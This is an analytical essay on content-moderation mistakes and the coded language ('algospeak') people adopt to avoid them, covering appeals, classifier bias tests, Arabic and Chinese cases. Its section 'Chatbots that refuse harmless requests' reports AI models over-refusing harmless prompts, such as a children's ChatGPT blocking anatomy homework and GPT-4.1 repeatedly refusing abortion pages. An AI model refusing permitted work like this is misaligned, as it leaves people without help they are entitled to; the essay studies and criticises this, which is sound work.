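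Platforms also affect how many people appeal. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not let Facebook and Instagram users challenge moderation decisions effectively, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). A company that made its appeal form harder to find would restore fewer posts and could then cite the lower number as evidence of accuracy.

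Reviewers can also reject appeals that they should accept. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, posted a TikTok video in which a staff member gave practical advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. TikTok's automated systems flagged the video for "violent and criminal behaviour", and TikTok removed it and gave the account a strike. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) reports that TikTok rejected the charity's appeal without a meaningful explanation. Full Fact got the strike lifted by completing a quiz on the guidelines, but the video stayed down. The charity published the article on 2 April 2026, and by 7 April TikTok had confirmed that the removal was a mistake and restored the video.

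If Full Fact had not had a public platform of its own, TikTok's records would probably still list the removal as upheld on appeal, and anyone who measured mistakes by successful appeals would count it as correct. Checking a random sample of removals, as Meta does, could have caught the error whether or not anyone complained. Full Fact suspects that the software reacted to keywords or themes, but cannot confirm this, and it asked whether TikTok had effectively barred it from discussing any conflict. A creator with less influence might have concluded that TikTok had done so and disguised the word "war" in the next video.

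Wrongly rejected appeals may become harder to notice as software takes over reviewing appeals as well as removing posts. By June 2026, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, according to a Financial Times finding cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). Meta says the models make 13% fewer errors than people, a much smaller reduction than the 60% it had announced from early tests on sexual solicitation. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that people who lose an account by mistake can often appeal only to more AI. A model could make fewer errors than human reviewers on average and still judge appeals badly if it misreads the same posts as the model that removed them. In the invented example above, a reviewer who wrongly rejected half of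 the justified appeals would reduce the reversal rate from 31% to 15%, so the platform would appear to make half as many mistakes.

### Independent reviewers

The Act also lets people in the EU take a dispute to a certified outside body. The evidence from these bodies is better in one respect, because the platform doesn't judge its own decisions. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the disputes it handled about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest from April 2025 to March 2026. The centre's staff decide whether the platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions it makes with reference to human rights, but their decisions aren't binding.

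The centre's reviewers disagreed with the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases where they could see the content. In nearly 600 cases about posts that a platform had removed, they disagreed 52% of the time (55% for Facebook, 49% for TikTok and 47% for Instagram). These rates are even less representative than those for ordinary appeals, because people who go to an outside body have to know that it exists and care enough to fill in another form, and are probably convinced they are right.

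The platforms also influence which cases the reviewers see. In 72% of its decisions, Appeals Centre Europe never received the content and ruled for the user by default. A default shows only that a platform didn't cooperate, so the 88% of decisions that platforms lost can't be treated as their error rate. The problem is worst for suspended accounts. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them but could review fewer than 150. It decided about a third of those for the user. If platforms are slower to hand over content when they expect to lose, the real share of bad suspensions among these disputes is higher than a third.

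The centre also hears from people who want a post taken down, and its reviewers disagreed with the platform even more often in these disputes, in 63% of over 2,100 cases. Many of the disputes came from campaign groups that had searched for violations. The Slovak association digiQ submitted hate speech, mostly in Slovak, that the platforms' filters had missed or never assessed, and won 84% of the cases that the centre could review. The same platform can therefore be too strict with some posts and too lax with others.

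### The coded subjects beside the appeal figures

Appeals Centre Europe breaks down its decisions by policy area, so readers can compare them with the subjects that people most often write about in coded language. The comparison is only approximate, because platforms name their policies after offences rather than subjects.

| Coded subject | Nearest policy area | Removals overturned | Decisions to leave a post up overturned |
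|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Restricted goods and services | 65 of 100 (65%) | 0 of 19 |
| Death and suicide | Suicide and self-harm | 10 of 18 (56%) | No figure |
| Sex | Adult nudity and sexual activity | 111 of 229 (48%) | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| War | Violent and graphic content | 6 of 14 (43%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| War | Dangerous organisations and individuals | 22 of 36 (61%) | 9 of 21 (43%) |
| LGBT subjects | None | No figure | No figure |

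The evidence agrees most clearly on drugs. The reviewers overturned nearly two thirds of the removals they saw, well above the 52% average, and never found that a platform should have removed something it had left up. Both results suggest too much enforcement. But these figures cover all restricted goods, which include firearms as well as drugs, and the centre doesn't say how many of the 100 posts were about drugs, or how many of those were harm-reduction advice rather than sales.

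The table includes 18 cases about suicide, the subject of the most famous code word, and reviewers overturned 10 of them. If these were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 34% to 75%, a range too wide to distinguish suicide from any other subject in the table. A person who writes "killed" about a video game may instead have the post removed under the rules on violence and crime, where reviewers overturned 12 of 20 removals.

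The figures for sex don't fit the idea that people use the most code where platforms make the most mistakes, because the overturn rate is 48%, slightly below average. But nudity rules apply largely to pictures, where respelling doesn't help, so these cases provide little evidence about whether a platform penalises the word "sex" in a caption, which is what someone who writes "seggs" is worried about.

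Sex stands out in the number of disputes, however. Adult nudity and sexual activity accounted for nearly two fifths of the removals that the reviewers examined. Users may respond to the number of mistakes they hear about rather than the rate. If a platform removes 10 million posts on one subject with 95% precision, it makes 500,000 mistakes. If it removes 100,000 on another with 70% precision, it makes 30,000. The first subject has the better record but will lead to far more videos complaining about unfair removals. Social Media Today reports that regulated goods and sensitive and mature themes were TikTok's main reasons for removals in the EU in late 2025, so the subjects that people disguise overlap with those TikTok acts on most.

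There is no single overturn rate for posts about war, because they can fall under different categories. A photograph of a bombed street might come under graphic content, and a post about an armed group under dangerous organisations. The overturn rates for these two categories differ by 18 percentage points, but the samples are tiny. TikTok removed Full Fact's video under neither category.

These records have no category for LGBT subjects because no platform has an official policy against them. If TikTok removes a video because it contains the word "lesbian", the mistake will be recorded under nudity, harassment or whatever other violation the software detected. A post removed for a reclaimed slur will probably be counted under hate speech, where the reviewers overturned 35 of 77 removals (45%). They also overturned 70% of decisions to leave reported hate speech up, and some of those posts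 were attacks on LGBT people. Neither figure can show whether platforms treat LGBT creators worse than others. That would take a sample of removed posts labelled by subject as well as by the rule they supposedly broke.

In Zhao's Chinese film captions, creators disguised 4.2% of words for poison and drugs, 3.2% of words for death and 2.6% of words for sex, which is the same order as the overturn rates of 65%, 56% and 48%. Three subjects would fall into the same order by chance one time in six, and the two sets of figures come from different platforms on different continents. The pattern also breaks if killing is included, because creators disguised words for killing most often, but the overturn rate for violence and crime was 60%, lower than the 65% for drugs.

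Meta could improve on this comparison by publishing the precision figures it already calculates for each kind of harm. Those figures would still leave out the mistakes that users prevent by writing in code, which could make a filter look better than it is. Suppose a filter removes 600 posts on some subject that break the rules and 400 that don't, for a precision of 60%. If the people behind 300 of those 400 posts learn to get past the filter by writing in code, it removes the same 600 forbidden posts and only 100 innocent ones. Its precision rises to 86%, though the software hasn't changed. The subject where people work hardest to avoid mistaken removals can therefore look like one of the better moderated ones.

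## Controlled tests of classifiers and language models

Platforms rarely let outsiders test their classifiers, but companies sell similar tools to other websites, and some are free to download. Researchers can run texts that people have labelled as innocent or harmful through such a tool and measure the share of innocent ones it flags, called the false positive rate. If a tool flags 30% of one group's innocent posts and 10% of another's, it treats the groups unequally, provided that the labels are right.

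Tests that use paired sentences depend less on labels. A researcher might compare the scores for "My neighbour is gay" and "My neighbour is straight". Since only one word differs, that word must account for any gap between the scores.

### Early results on dialect and drag queens

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on two widely used collections of crowdworker-labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They used another model to estimate from its vocabulary whether each tweet was in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not exclusive to them. The classifier trained on the smaller collection labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English.

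Overall accuracy did not reveal this, since the same classifier was right about 94.3% of the African American English tweets and only 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. An accuracy of 94.3% is compatible with a false-positive rate of 46.3% only if the crowdworkers had labelled at least 87% of the African American English tweets offensive, so that a classifier could do well by flagging nearly all of them. The labels were part of the problem. In a further experiment, workers said that 42.5% of such tweets could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions pointed out the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. If the original labels were too harsh, even the 46.3% is probably too low, because some of the tweets that the classifier "correctly" flagged were harmless.

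Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber also found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on five different sets of tweets, according to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026).

Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, were interested in "mock impoliteness", the friendly insults that LGBTQ people use among themselves to cope with hostility. They used Google's Perspective to score the toxicity of tweets by prominent American drag queens. Perspective rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

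This comparison doesn't give a false positive rate. A white nationalist can call a race inferior in polite words, and a tool that measures rudeness will give him a low score. The study is better evidence that rudeness is a poor proxy for hatred, which matters if a platform uses a toxicity score to enforce a rule against hate speech.

### Commercial moderation services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial services in 2024, using more than five million queries. They used four collections of text, each half hateful and half not. The services wrongly flagged these shares of the innocent texts:

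| Service | ToxiGen (mostly implicit hate, partly machine-written) | Social Bias Inference Corpus (stereotypes) | Civil Comments (long comments) | HateXplain (short, explicit posts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 13% | 8% | 44% |
| Google | 39% | 50% | 58% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 16% | 32% | 20% | 61% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 9% | 17% | 41% |
| Perspective | 1% | 22% | 3% | 42% |

The rates for one service vary so much because some innocent texts are far harder to judge than others. HateXplain's innocent posts often use the same crude vocabulary as its many abusive ones, so the two-in-five rate at which OpenAI's tool flagged them may not apply to ordinary posts. A low rate of false flags doesn't necessarily mean a tool works well. Perspective flagged almost none of ToxiGen's innocent texts but missed 75% of the hateful ones.

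Google's service did worst. In an extreme case, it flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

Hartmann and colleagues also made thousands of sentence pairs by replacing words for minorities with words for the corresponding majority. Words for LGBTQ people raised the hate score in every service. "Gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05. Words for Latino people mostly scored lower than the word "white", so mentioning a minority doesn't always raise the score. The researchers suspect that sentences containing "gay" in the training data were overwhelmingly hateful.

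This is some of the best support for the belief, held by creators who write "le$bian", that software reacts to the name of their identity regardless of what they say about it. Several commercial tools did so in 2024. But an extra 0.24 matters only for posts near the threshold. If a platform acts at 0.7, a rise from 0.50 to 0.74 would trigger action, but a rise from 0.10 to 0.34 would not.

*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reports that an open model, toxic-bert, gave African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times that of standard American English. Ghimire built a tool with an adjustable threshold to show how a seemingly neutral setting, chosen by people, turns the biased score into discrimination. The ratio alone doesn't determine how many posts a filter would block, because scores of 0.18 and 0.10 have the same ratio and both would pass almost any filter.

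### Reclaimed slurs

Many platforms are now replacing such classifiers with language models that apply a written policy. This should help with reclaimed slurs, because whether they are abusive depends on who is speaking and why.

Fair tests are hard to build because members of the same community disagree about which uses of a slur are acceptable. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), Chance, Pattichis and colleagues asked 21 people to judge 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. All the annotators belonged to a community that had reclaimed the slur they judged. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.21 for the one against women. The annotators were recruited through networks for AI researchers, so they may not be typical, but a more varied group would probably not have agreed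 much more. For many such posts, even the people the slur targets disagree about whether a removal is a false positive.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, then gave the 300 posts to four general language models and four built by companies for moderation, and compared the results with the annotators' majority vote. On a similar scale, agreement ran from −0.10 to 0.30, and for the slur against Black people it was at or below zero for nearly every model. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about that often. Only two systems did better, both after the researchers had given them definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

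Some of this failure comes from the test. A majority label is weak evidence when annotators split three to two. WildGuard had the worst result, flagging every reclaimed post, but it was designed to check requests to chatbots, and the researchers counted its verdict "harmful request" as "derogatory". The models are also no longer current; GPT-4o, one of the better ones, dates from 2024.

When Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy of ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, saying that reclaimed language was not a violation, the model's performance improved more than any other system's. But its estimated probability of a violation fell for hateful posts (by 0.06) as well as for reclaimed ones (by 0.13). Much of the gain came from flagging less overall. Adding definitions made two of the general models worse. Two of the moderation models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, cannot accept new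 definitions, so a platform using them could not correct the problem by rewriting its policy.

### Suicide, therapy and reproductive health

The evidence on health is more mixed. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, ran 258 counselling transcripts through three moderation tools. OpenAI's tool flagged 2% and ShieldGemma flagged 1%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that moderation software flags any talk of mental distress. Both missed more than 90% of the responses that the researchers considered toxic or inappropriate from a counsellor.

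Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%, and about nine in ten of those flags were for "specialized advice". Meta's categories treat medical, legal and financial advice as unsafe. That may be sensible for a chatbot, but a counsellor is supposed to give advice. Most of these flags would therefore be accurate under the tool's own rule, but a social media company that adopted the tool without changing the category would have an overbroad rule.

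In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) had a psychiatrist sort 516 posts from a Reddit forum for suicidal people into four levels of severity, from general warning signs to an attempt. Moderation services separated high-risk from low-risk posts well, but they were poor at telling the four levels apart and too often chose the most severe one. This may not matter much if a platform offers a helpline number to everyone above a certain score. But if it removes posts or calls the police at the top level, someone who mentions a passing thought could get the response meant for an emergency.

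*RELIANCE* (2026) tested moderation tools on reproductive health questions that people might ask a chatbot about TikTok videos. OpenAI's tool wrongly flagged 3.57% of them, including "How much kicking should a pregnant woman feel?", which it classed as violence. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma flagged none. Most people would never notice a 3.57% error rate in a single post, but a midwife who posted 100 videos a year could expect three or four wrongful flags if the tool flagged her videos at the same rate as the questions.

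### From a test to a platform

In most test sets, half the posts are harmful, but the share on real platforms is much smaller. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* by taking representative samples of all public tweets from 21 September 2022. Native speakers of eight languages labelled 540,000 tweets, of which 0.29% were hateful on average. No threshold on the best available classifiers gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, a leading language model in late 2025, caught most of the hateful tweets but also flagged a great many innocent ones.

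About half the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. If a platform deleted that share of 100,000 tweets, it would remove 3,200, of which 145 would be hateful, so more than 95% of the deletions would be mistakes. Many of the wrongly deleted tweets would contain swearing but target no protected group. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using software to rank posts for human reviewers rather than to make the decisions.

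The classifiers performed worst in non-European languages. Twitter would have needed at least ten times as many moderators to prevent as much exposure to hate in Arabic as about 1,000 could in German. Arabic has hundreds of millions of speakers, so people who write in smaller languages, which have less training text, may well fare even worse.

But the same study shows that a classifier's test errors can't be treated as a platform's removals. Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and Twitter had removed them hardly more often than other tweets, so it evidently wasn't deleting everything that scored highly. It did remove adult content more often, at a rate about 17 percentage points higher than for neutral tweets after adjustment for other differences. A Twitter user in 2022 therefore had more reason to disguise pornography than hatred, though this doesn't show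 that the word "sex" alone was risky.

An investigator would need to know which tool a platform used, at what threshold, and whether a person checked the result to predict wrongful removals from a test. Nextdoor's trial with Perspective is a rare case where the tool and the threshold are public. The tests make users' suspicions about TikTok plausible but do not confirm them.

### Chatbots that refuse harmless requests

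Language models can make the same error, called over-refusal, when they refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. XSTest, a set of prompts from 2024, was an early test for over-refusal. It mixes harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, with similar prompts that are unsafe.

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) combined XSTest with six other test sets and asked models to flag unsafe content, which measures how they judge requests rather than how often they refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, flagged 85% of the harmless items. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% but missed 54% of the harmful ones. GPT-5.4-mini, the newest model in the comparison, flagged 10% and missed 19%. Even the more balanced models flagged harmless items more often on XSTest than on a set of dialogues, so alarming words still led to false flags.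 These are mostly small models, and the strongest current ones may do considerably better.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026) found that the version of ChatGPT for children blocked some harmless questions about anatomy homework, historical texts that quoted slurs, and how to avoid being hacked. This overblocking was worst when a prompt contained a keyword from a forbidden category, while some borderline sexual material got through when it avoided explicit terms. A pupil could therefore be blocked for using the correct anatomical word but get an answer by using a euphemism. Sex educators on TikTok say they have learned the same lesson there.

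Refusals can also change without notice. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked how models responded to pages on various subjects. When GPT-4.1 began refusing a page about abortion, the researchers repeated the prompt 100 times. The model refused explicitly 88 times and indirectly the other 12. It also refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times out of 100, though it had not refused that page before. It never refused a control page on skilled workers. OpenAI had not announced a policy change, so a user who found that the word "abortion" had stopped working would have been right but would have had no published rule to consult.

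A chatbot user can learn what triggers moderation more easily than a TikTok creator can, because the refusal is visible and she can reword her question and see the result within seconds. This is a small paired test, and the developer's records contain both versions. Developers could search for refusals followed by a mild rewording and a helpful answer, an easily found sign of a possible false positive. They would still have to read a sample, because people with harmful aims also reword their questions, and a pupil who adds "for my biology homework" has supplied context and not just a disguise. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), on people who seek mental health support from chatbots, similarly treats a refusal as part of a longer interaction rather than as a single reply.

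### When software can read the codes

Language models can recognise many code words that would defeat a word list. If they also understood the posts, people would have no reason to disguise harmless speech. There is some evidence that training models to reason before answering helps. Hu compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version that other developers had trained this way. False alarms fell from 85% to about 17%, while missed harm rose from 8% to 21%. But in the test of suicide posts, Krishnan and colleagues found that reasoning improved ratings of short statements written by clinicians and worsened ratings of long, untidy Reddit posts, which are closer to what platforms have to moderate.

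A model may recognise a code word without being able to judge the speech it appears in. If a system reads "le$bian" as "lesbian" and then treats the word as a sign of hate, the writer loses the protection of the altered spelling, and the system still makes the mistake that led her to use it. In 2022, TikTok's search already blocked "sewer slide", whatever the person was looking for. Hartmann and colleagues found that altered spellings explained at most 3% of the missed hate they examined, while implicit hate, which needs no special spelling, explained about a fifth or more. Their texts may have contained few disguised words, so this doesn't prove that the services could read such words, but it suggests that decoding spellings would do little about the hate these tools miss.

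Better software could increase the number of people wrongly penalised. Suppose again that 1,000 people each spend $10 disguising permitted videos about suicide, and the filter penalises none of them. The platform then installs a model that understands the coded language and makes only 30 mistakes, where the old filter would have made 100 on plain wording. Each mistake costs $200. The total cost falls from $10,000 to $6,000, and everyone can go back to plain English, but 30 people now lose a video where none did before. Moderation would be harsher for those 30 people, even though the filter had improved.

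People who still want to hide can invent more obscure codes, past the point where Fillies and colleagues expect most readers to lose the meaning. Such codes suit a drug dealer, who needs only his customers to understand him, better than a sex educator who wants to reach teenagers who have never heard of her. Once software can decode every spelling those teenagers understand, she can't use spelling to hide her posts from it and still reach them.

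## Cases where the restriction is independently documented

An investigator can test how reliably coded wording points to overblocked subjects only by starting with restrictions known from another source. Such sources exist for posts about Palestine on Facebook and Instagram, and for political posts in China. In both cases outsiders studied what moderators had removed, so their findings can show whether people who wrote in code had guessed the restrictions correctly. Two cases are too few to estimate how often coded wording gives a false alarm, and these two aren't typical, since investigators mostly look where people are already complaining.

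### Arabic posts in May 2021

In the spring of 2021, the planned eviction of Palestinian families from Sheikh Jarrah, a neighbourhood of East Jerusalem, led to protests and then to fighting between Israel and Hamas. Palestinians complained that Meta was removing their posts about these events. The Oversight Board, an outside body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, called for an independent examination, and Meta commissioned one from BSR, a sustainable business consultancy. BSR interviewed Meta's staff and affected users, reviewed individual removals and saw internal data, though it considered the data too unreliable to publish in detail.

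BSR reported in September 2022 that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content, after allowing for the number of speakers. Hebrew posts that broke the rules were more likely to stay up than Arabic ones, though both kinds of mistake occurred in both languages. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the fighting. BSR found no sign that Meta meant to treat Palestinians worse. It also had no figures for how often posts in each language broke the rules, so it could not say what the removal rates should have been.

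BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect. Few people speak it compared with other kinds of Arabic, and the training data probably included mistakes by moderators who didn't understand it. The number of cases also rose up to tenfold on the worst days, and Meta had too few Arabic and Hebrew speakers to review them.

In the clearest mistake, a worker at one of Meta's contractors added #AlAqsa to a blocklist while copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Instagram then hid the hashtag from search results. Most people were using it to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had entered during prayers on 7 May. This was miscalibration, as when AOL's filter blocked the name Scunthorpe, except that here a person had chosen the term to block.

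A later study led by Walid Magdy supports BSR's view of the Arabic removals. His team examined 448 Arabic posts about the 2021 conflict that Facebook had deleted and concluded that more than half should have stayed up, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Deleted posts on Middle East conflict broke no rules*. Only Facebook has a complete record of what it deleted, so the share of mistaken deletions among all its Arabic removals could be quite different.

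### Writing without dots

Many Arabic letters differ only in their dots. The letters for *b*, *t* and *th* (ب, ت and ث), for example, have the same basic shape. The earliest Arabic writing had no dots, and a fluent reader can usually read without them by using context. Computers store dotted and undotted letters as different characters, so a filter that searches for a dotted word will not find the undotted version.

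Al-Monitor's *How Egyptians are using an ancient Arabic script to evade censors* (2021) shows that people were using the script on Facebook and Twitter by 16 May 2021. Mashkoor's *Arabic users trick algorithms to keep Palestinian content online* reports that five friends also launched Tajawz, a website that disguised Arabic text automatically. Such a tool lets people write in code with almost no effort.

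Users were right to be suspicious in this case. They reported the hidden hashtag on 11 May, Meta explained the error the next day, and people were writing without dots within the week. BSR confirmed the wider pattern 16 months later. People had discovered that pattern without the undotted posts, which responded to public evidence and added little to it. Arab News' *Facebook, Instagram accused of bias by censoring Palestinian content* quotes the digital rights group 7amleh, which had already persuaded Facebook to restore "tens or hundreds" of removed posts and accounts.

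Posts written without dots also gave little evidence of what caused the restriction. Removing the dots from a whole post shows that the writer expects software to penalise Arabic writing on this subject, but not whether she blames a bad classifier, a blocklist or a strict rule. In some cases the cause had nothing to do with wording. On 5 and 6 May a technical fault stopped people worldwide from sharing posts in their Instagram stories. Meta also deliberately reduced the spread of all heavily reshared posts in the region, regardless of content. Removing the dots would not have helped a user who lost her audience for either reason.

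People whose posts did break the rules could also use the disguise. Middle East Eye's *Facebook users deploy old Arabic font to bypass algorithm, support Palestinians* describes a widely shared test post that read "Death to Israel" in Arabic without dots, which Facebook's software did not catch. Nobody seems to have posted the dotted version for comparison, so the test doesn't prove that removing the dots was what kept the post from being caught.

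### The complaints of October 2023

Complaints increased again after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel began its military campaign in Gaza. For *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023), Human Rights Watch asked the public for examples of online censorship from any point of view, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, and received 1,285 reports by 28 November. It excluded reports that had too little evidence, were on other subjects or might be incitement, and added some public examples. Of the resulting 1,050 cases on Facebook and Instagram, all but one involved peaceful support for Palestine.

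That ratio doesn't mean that Meta removed a thousand pro-Palestinian posts for every pro-Israeli one. The people who answered Human Rights Watch's call for cases must have followed the organisation or known someone who did, and must have expected a sympathetic hearing. Human Rights Watch says that its cases may not reflect the overall distribution. They are better evidence of the kinds of mistake Meta made than of how often it made them.

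Many of these mistakes were unrelated to Arabic, since most of the posts were in English. Meta's most common reason was spam, which it cited when removing comments such as "Free Palestine" and "Ceasefire Now". Perhaps its software reacted to thousands of people posting the same short phrase. If so, an unusual spelling might have saved a comment by making it less repetitive, and its author would have concluded that Meta was censoring the word "Palestine". Meta also used its nudity rule to remove a photograph of a dead father holding his dead daughter, though both were clothed, and no respelling would have prevented that.

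Human Rights Watch reports that Instagram users used deliberate misspellings and symbols, partly to avoid automated moderation. *Lexical algorithmic resistance* (Hosny and Nasef, 2025) describes a similar practice among Arab Facebook users that was already conspicuous in 2021 and became more so during the war. These findings concern Meta and can't be extended to TikTok, where Ibrahim and Girmay's audit found no clear gap in reach between pro-Palestinian and pro-Israeli accounts but could not rule one out.

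### The word "shaheed"

Some users disguised particular words instead of whole posts, which gives an investigator much more evidence. In 2020, Hassan Slaieh, a journalist in Gaza, had to start his Facebook page from scratch for the 17th time. According to Dawn's *How Facebook's language gaps muzzle political speech*, he had learned to avoid the usual Arabic words for "martyr" and "prisoner", and to put symbols or spaces between the letters of militant groups' names.

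Meta had a rule about *shaheed*, the Arabic word for "martyr". Whenever a post used the word for someone on Meta's list of dangerous people and organisations, which is based partly on US government lists, Meta treated it as praise and removed the post. Meta normally allows people to report on, neutrally discuss or condemn those on the list, but it made no such exception for this word. It told the Oversight Board that "shaheed" probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

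In February 2023, Meta asked the Oversight Board for advice about its ban on calling designated dangerous individuals "shaheed". The Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024) explains that the word has many meanings besides "martyr" in the English sense. People use it for victims of accidents, wars and terrorist attacks, and it is also a personal name. The Board concluded that the ban was overbroad and disproportionately affected Arabic speakers and Muslims.

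The Oversight Board's opinion distinguishes two kinds of wrongful removal that a user would find hard to tell apart. Suppose a man complains about potholes in his street, which is named after a designated person and has "shaheed" in its name. Meta's rule required moderators to remove his post, so the fault was in the rule, and Meta would have counted the removal as correct when it measured precision. Suppose instead that a woman uses the word for a brother killed in a terrorist attack, and names the attackers. The rule allowed her post, so removing it would be a false positive. The Board thought the blanket rule also made this second mistake more common, because it discouraged moderators from considering context.

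Slaieh had therefore identified a real restriction more than three years before the Board described it in detail. But he could not have learned its limits from his removals, because the rule applied only to designated people and Meta doesn't publish its list of them. A journalist who stopped using "shaheed" altogether would also have stopped using it for the many dead people Meta allowed him to describe that way.

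After the October 2023 attack, the Board commissioned a review of more than 12,000 public posts containing the word "shaheed". Only two supported Hamas, and nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties. The review could not include posts that Meta had already removed, so it doesn't show how often people use the word to praise killers. Some Board members wanted to keep the ban because terrorist groups use the word this way, which may help them recruit. Others in the minority thought there was too little evidence about both the harm and the number of wrongful removals, and preferred to err on the side of safety. Nobody disputes that the restriction existed, but whether it was overbroad depends partly on how one weighs these risks.

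Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) records that in July 2024 the company agreed to drop the blanket ban. Meta would remove a post that the ban had covered only if the post broke another rule or contained one of three signs of violence: a picture of a weapon, a stated intention to carry or use one, or a mention of a designated attack. Meta declined to publish its accuracy by language or region.

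The Board's data team found that the daily number of posts with more than 50,000 views that contained "shaheed" rose by 19.5% after the change, according to Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025). Meta was probably removing fewer of them. But some writers may have gone back to the plain spelling, and events in the war may have led more people to use the word. If writers were returning to the plain spelling, disguised spellings should have become rarer over the same months, so counting those would help test this explanation.

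Meta also says it has acted on BSR's findings about dialect. Meta (2025) reports that since November 2024 it has sent Arabic posts to moderators who are likely to understand the dialect used. It expects this to reduce errors but gives no measurements.

### What Chinese censors delete

Chinese political codes are older than the word "algospeak" and often funnier. In 2009 internet users invented the "grass mud horse", an alpaca-like animal whose Chinese name, *caonima*, sounds almost the same as an obscene insult about someone's mother. In songs and videos it fought the "river crab", *hexie*, which sounds like the word for "harmony". The government said it was building a "harmonious society", so when their posts disappeared, users joked that the censors had "harmonised" them. More practical codes include "May 35th", which stands for 4 June, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, and "go for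 a walk", which people have used to invite one another to demonstrations.

In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) tested whether the censors' main concern was to stop people from insulting the government, as these codes might suggest. They downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could delete them, then checked which ones disappeared. For each burst of posts about a particular event, they compared the share deleted with the share usually deleted on the same topic.

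Deletions rose by an average of 27 percentage points when an event could bring people onto the streets, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship. They fell by 1 point during bursts of discussion about government policy and by 4 points during bursts about other news. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* gives the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei in April 2011 as an example of an event that brought a sharp rise in deletions.

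This method can't detect posts that websites block before anyone sees them, so the researchers followed it with an experiment. According to PDEL's *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*, their assistants opened 200 accounts on 100 sites and wrote 1,200 different posts. They randomly assigned the types of post to the accounts, so the results are unlikely to simply reflect who was writing. The researchers found that sites routinely published criticism of the state, its leaders and their policies. Posts about collective action were much more likely to be censored, and King stresses in *Reverse Engineering Chinese Censorship* that it made no difference whether they supported or opposed the government.

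Some codes, such as "walk" for a demonstration, fit this pattern well because they disguised what censors deleted most. Puns on leaders' names fit it badly, because most plain criticism of leaders stayed up. King and his colleagues found that censors also deleted a lot of pornography and criticism of the censors themselves, and the grass mud horse, an obscene joke about censorship, comes close to both. An investigator who ranked subjects by the number of puns would have found some of the restricted ones, but would probably have overestimated how often censors deleted insults to politicians, and might have missed that they also deleted posts praising the government's handling of a protest.

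People may still have had good reason to disguise their insults. The studies measured deletion, but writers may fear the police more than losing a post, and a pun at least lets them deny what they meant. In that case, the coded language is accurate evidence of fear, but the fear has little to do with how often posts are deleted.

It is also unclear how many censors the puns deceived. *Reverse Engineering Chinese Censorship* (King, 2014) estimated that about 200,000 people in government and inside social media companies censored posts by hand. A homophone can get past a keyword list, but anyone who speaks Mandarin will understand a famous one. If such a post stayed up, a censor may well have read it and decided that it didn't matter.

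*Dilemma of Criticism*, an article on the Chinese media, contrasts King's explanation with other scholars' view that the Communist Party mostly bans news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The two explanations overlap, since large protests threaten legitimacy, but they differ on scandals that embarrass the Party without prompting protests.

The findings are also more than a decade old, and the authorities now openly target speech that has little to do with protest. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, began a two-month campaign against posts that stir up antagonism or spread pessimism. Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* (2025) lists mockery of "bizarre bosses" and complaints about family trauma among the sentiments reportedly flagged as negative.

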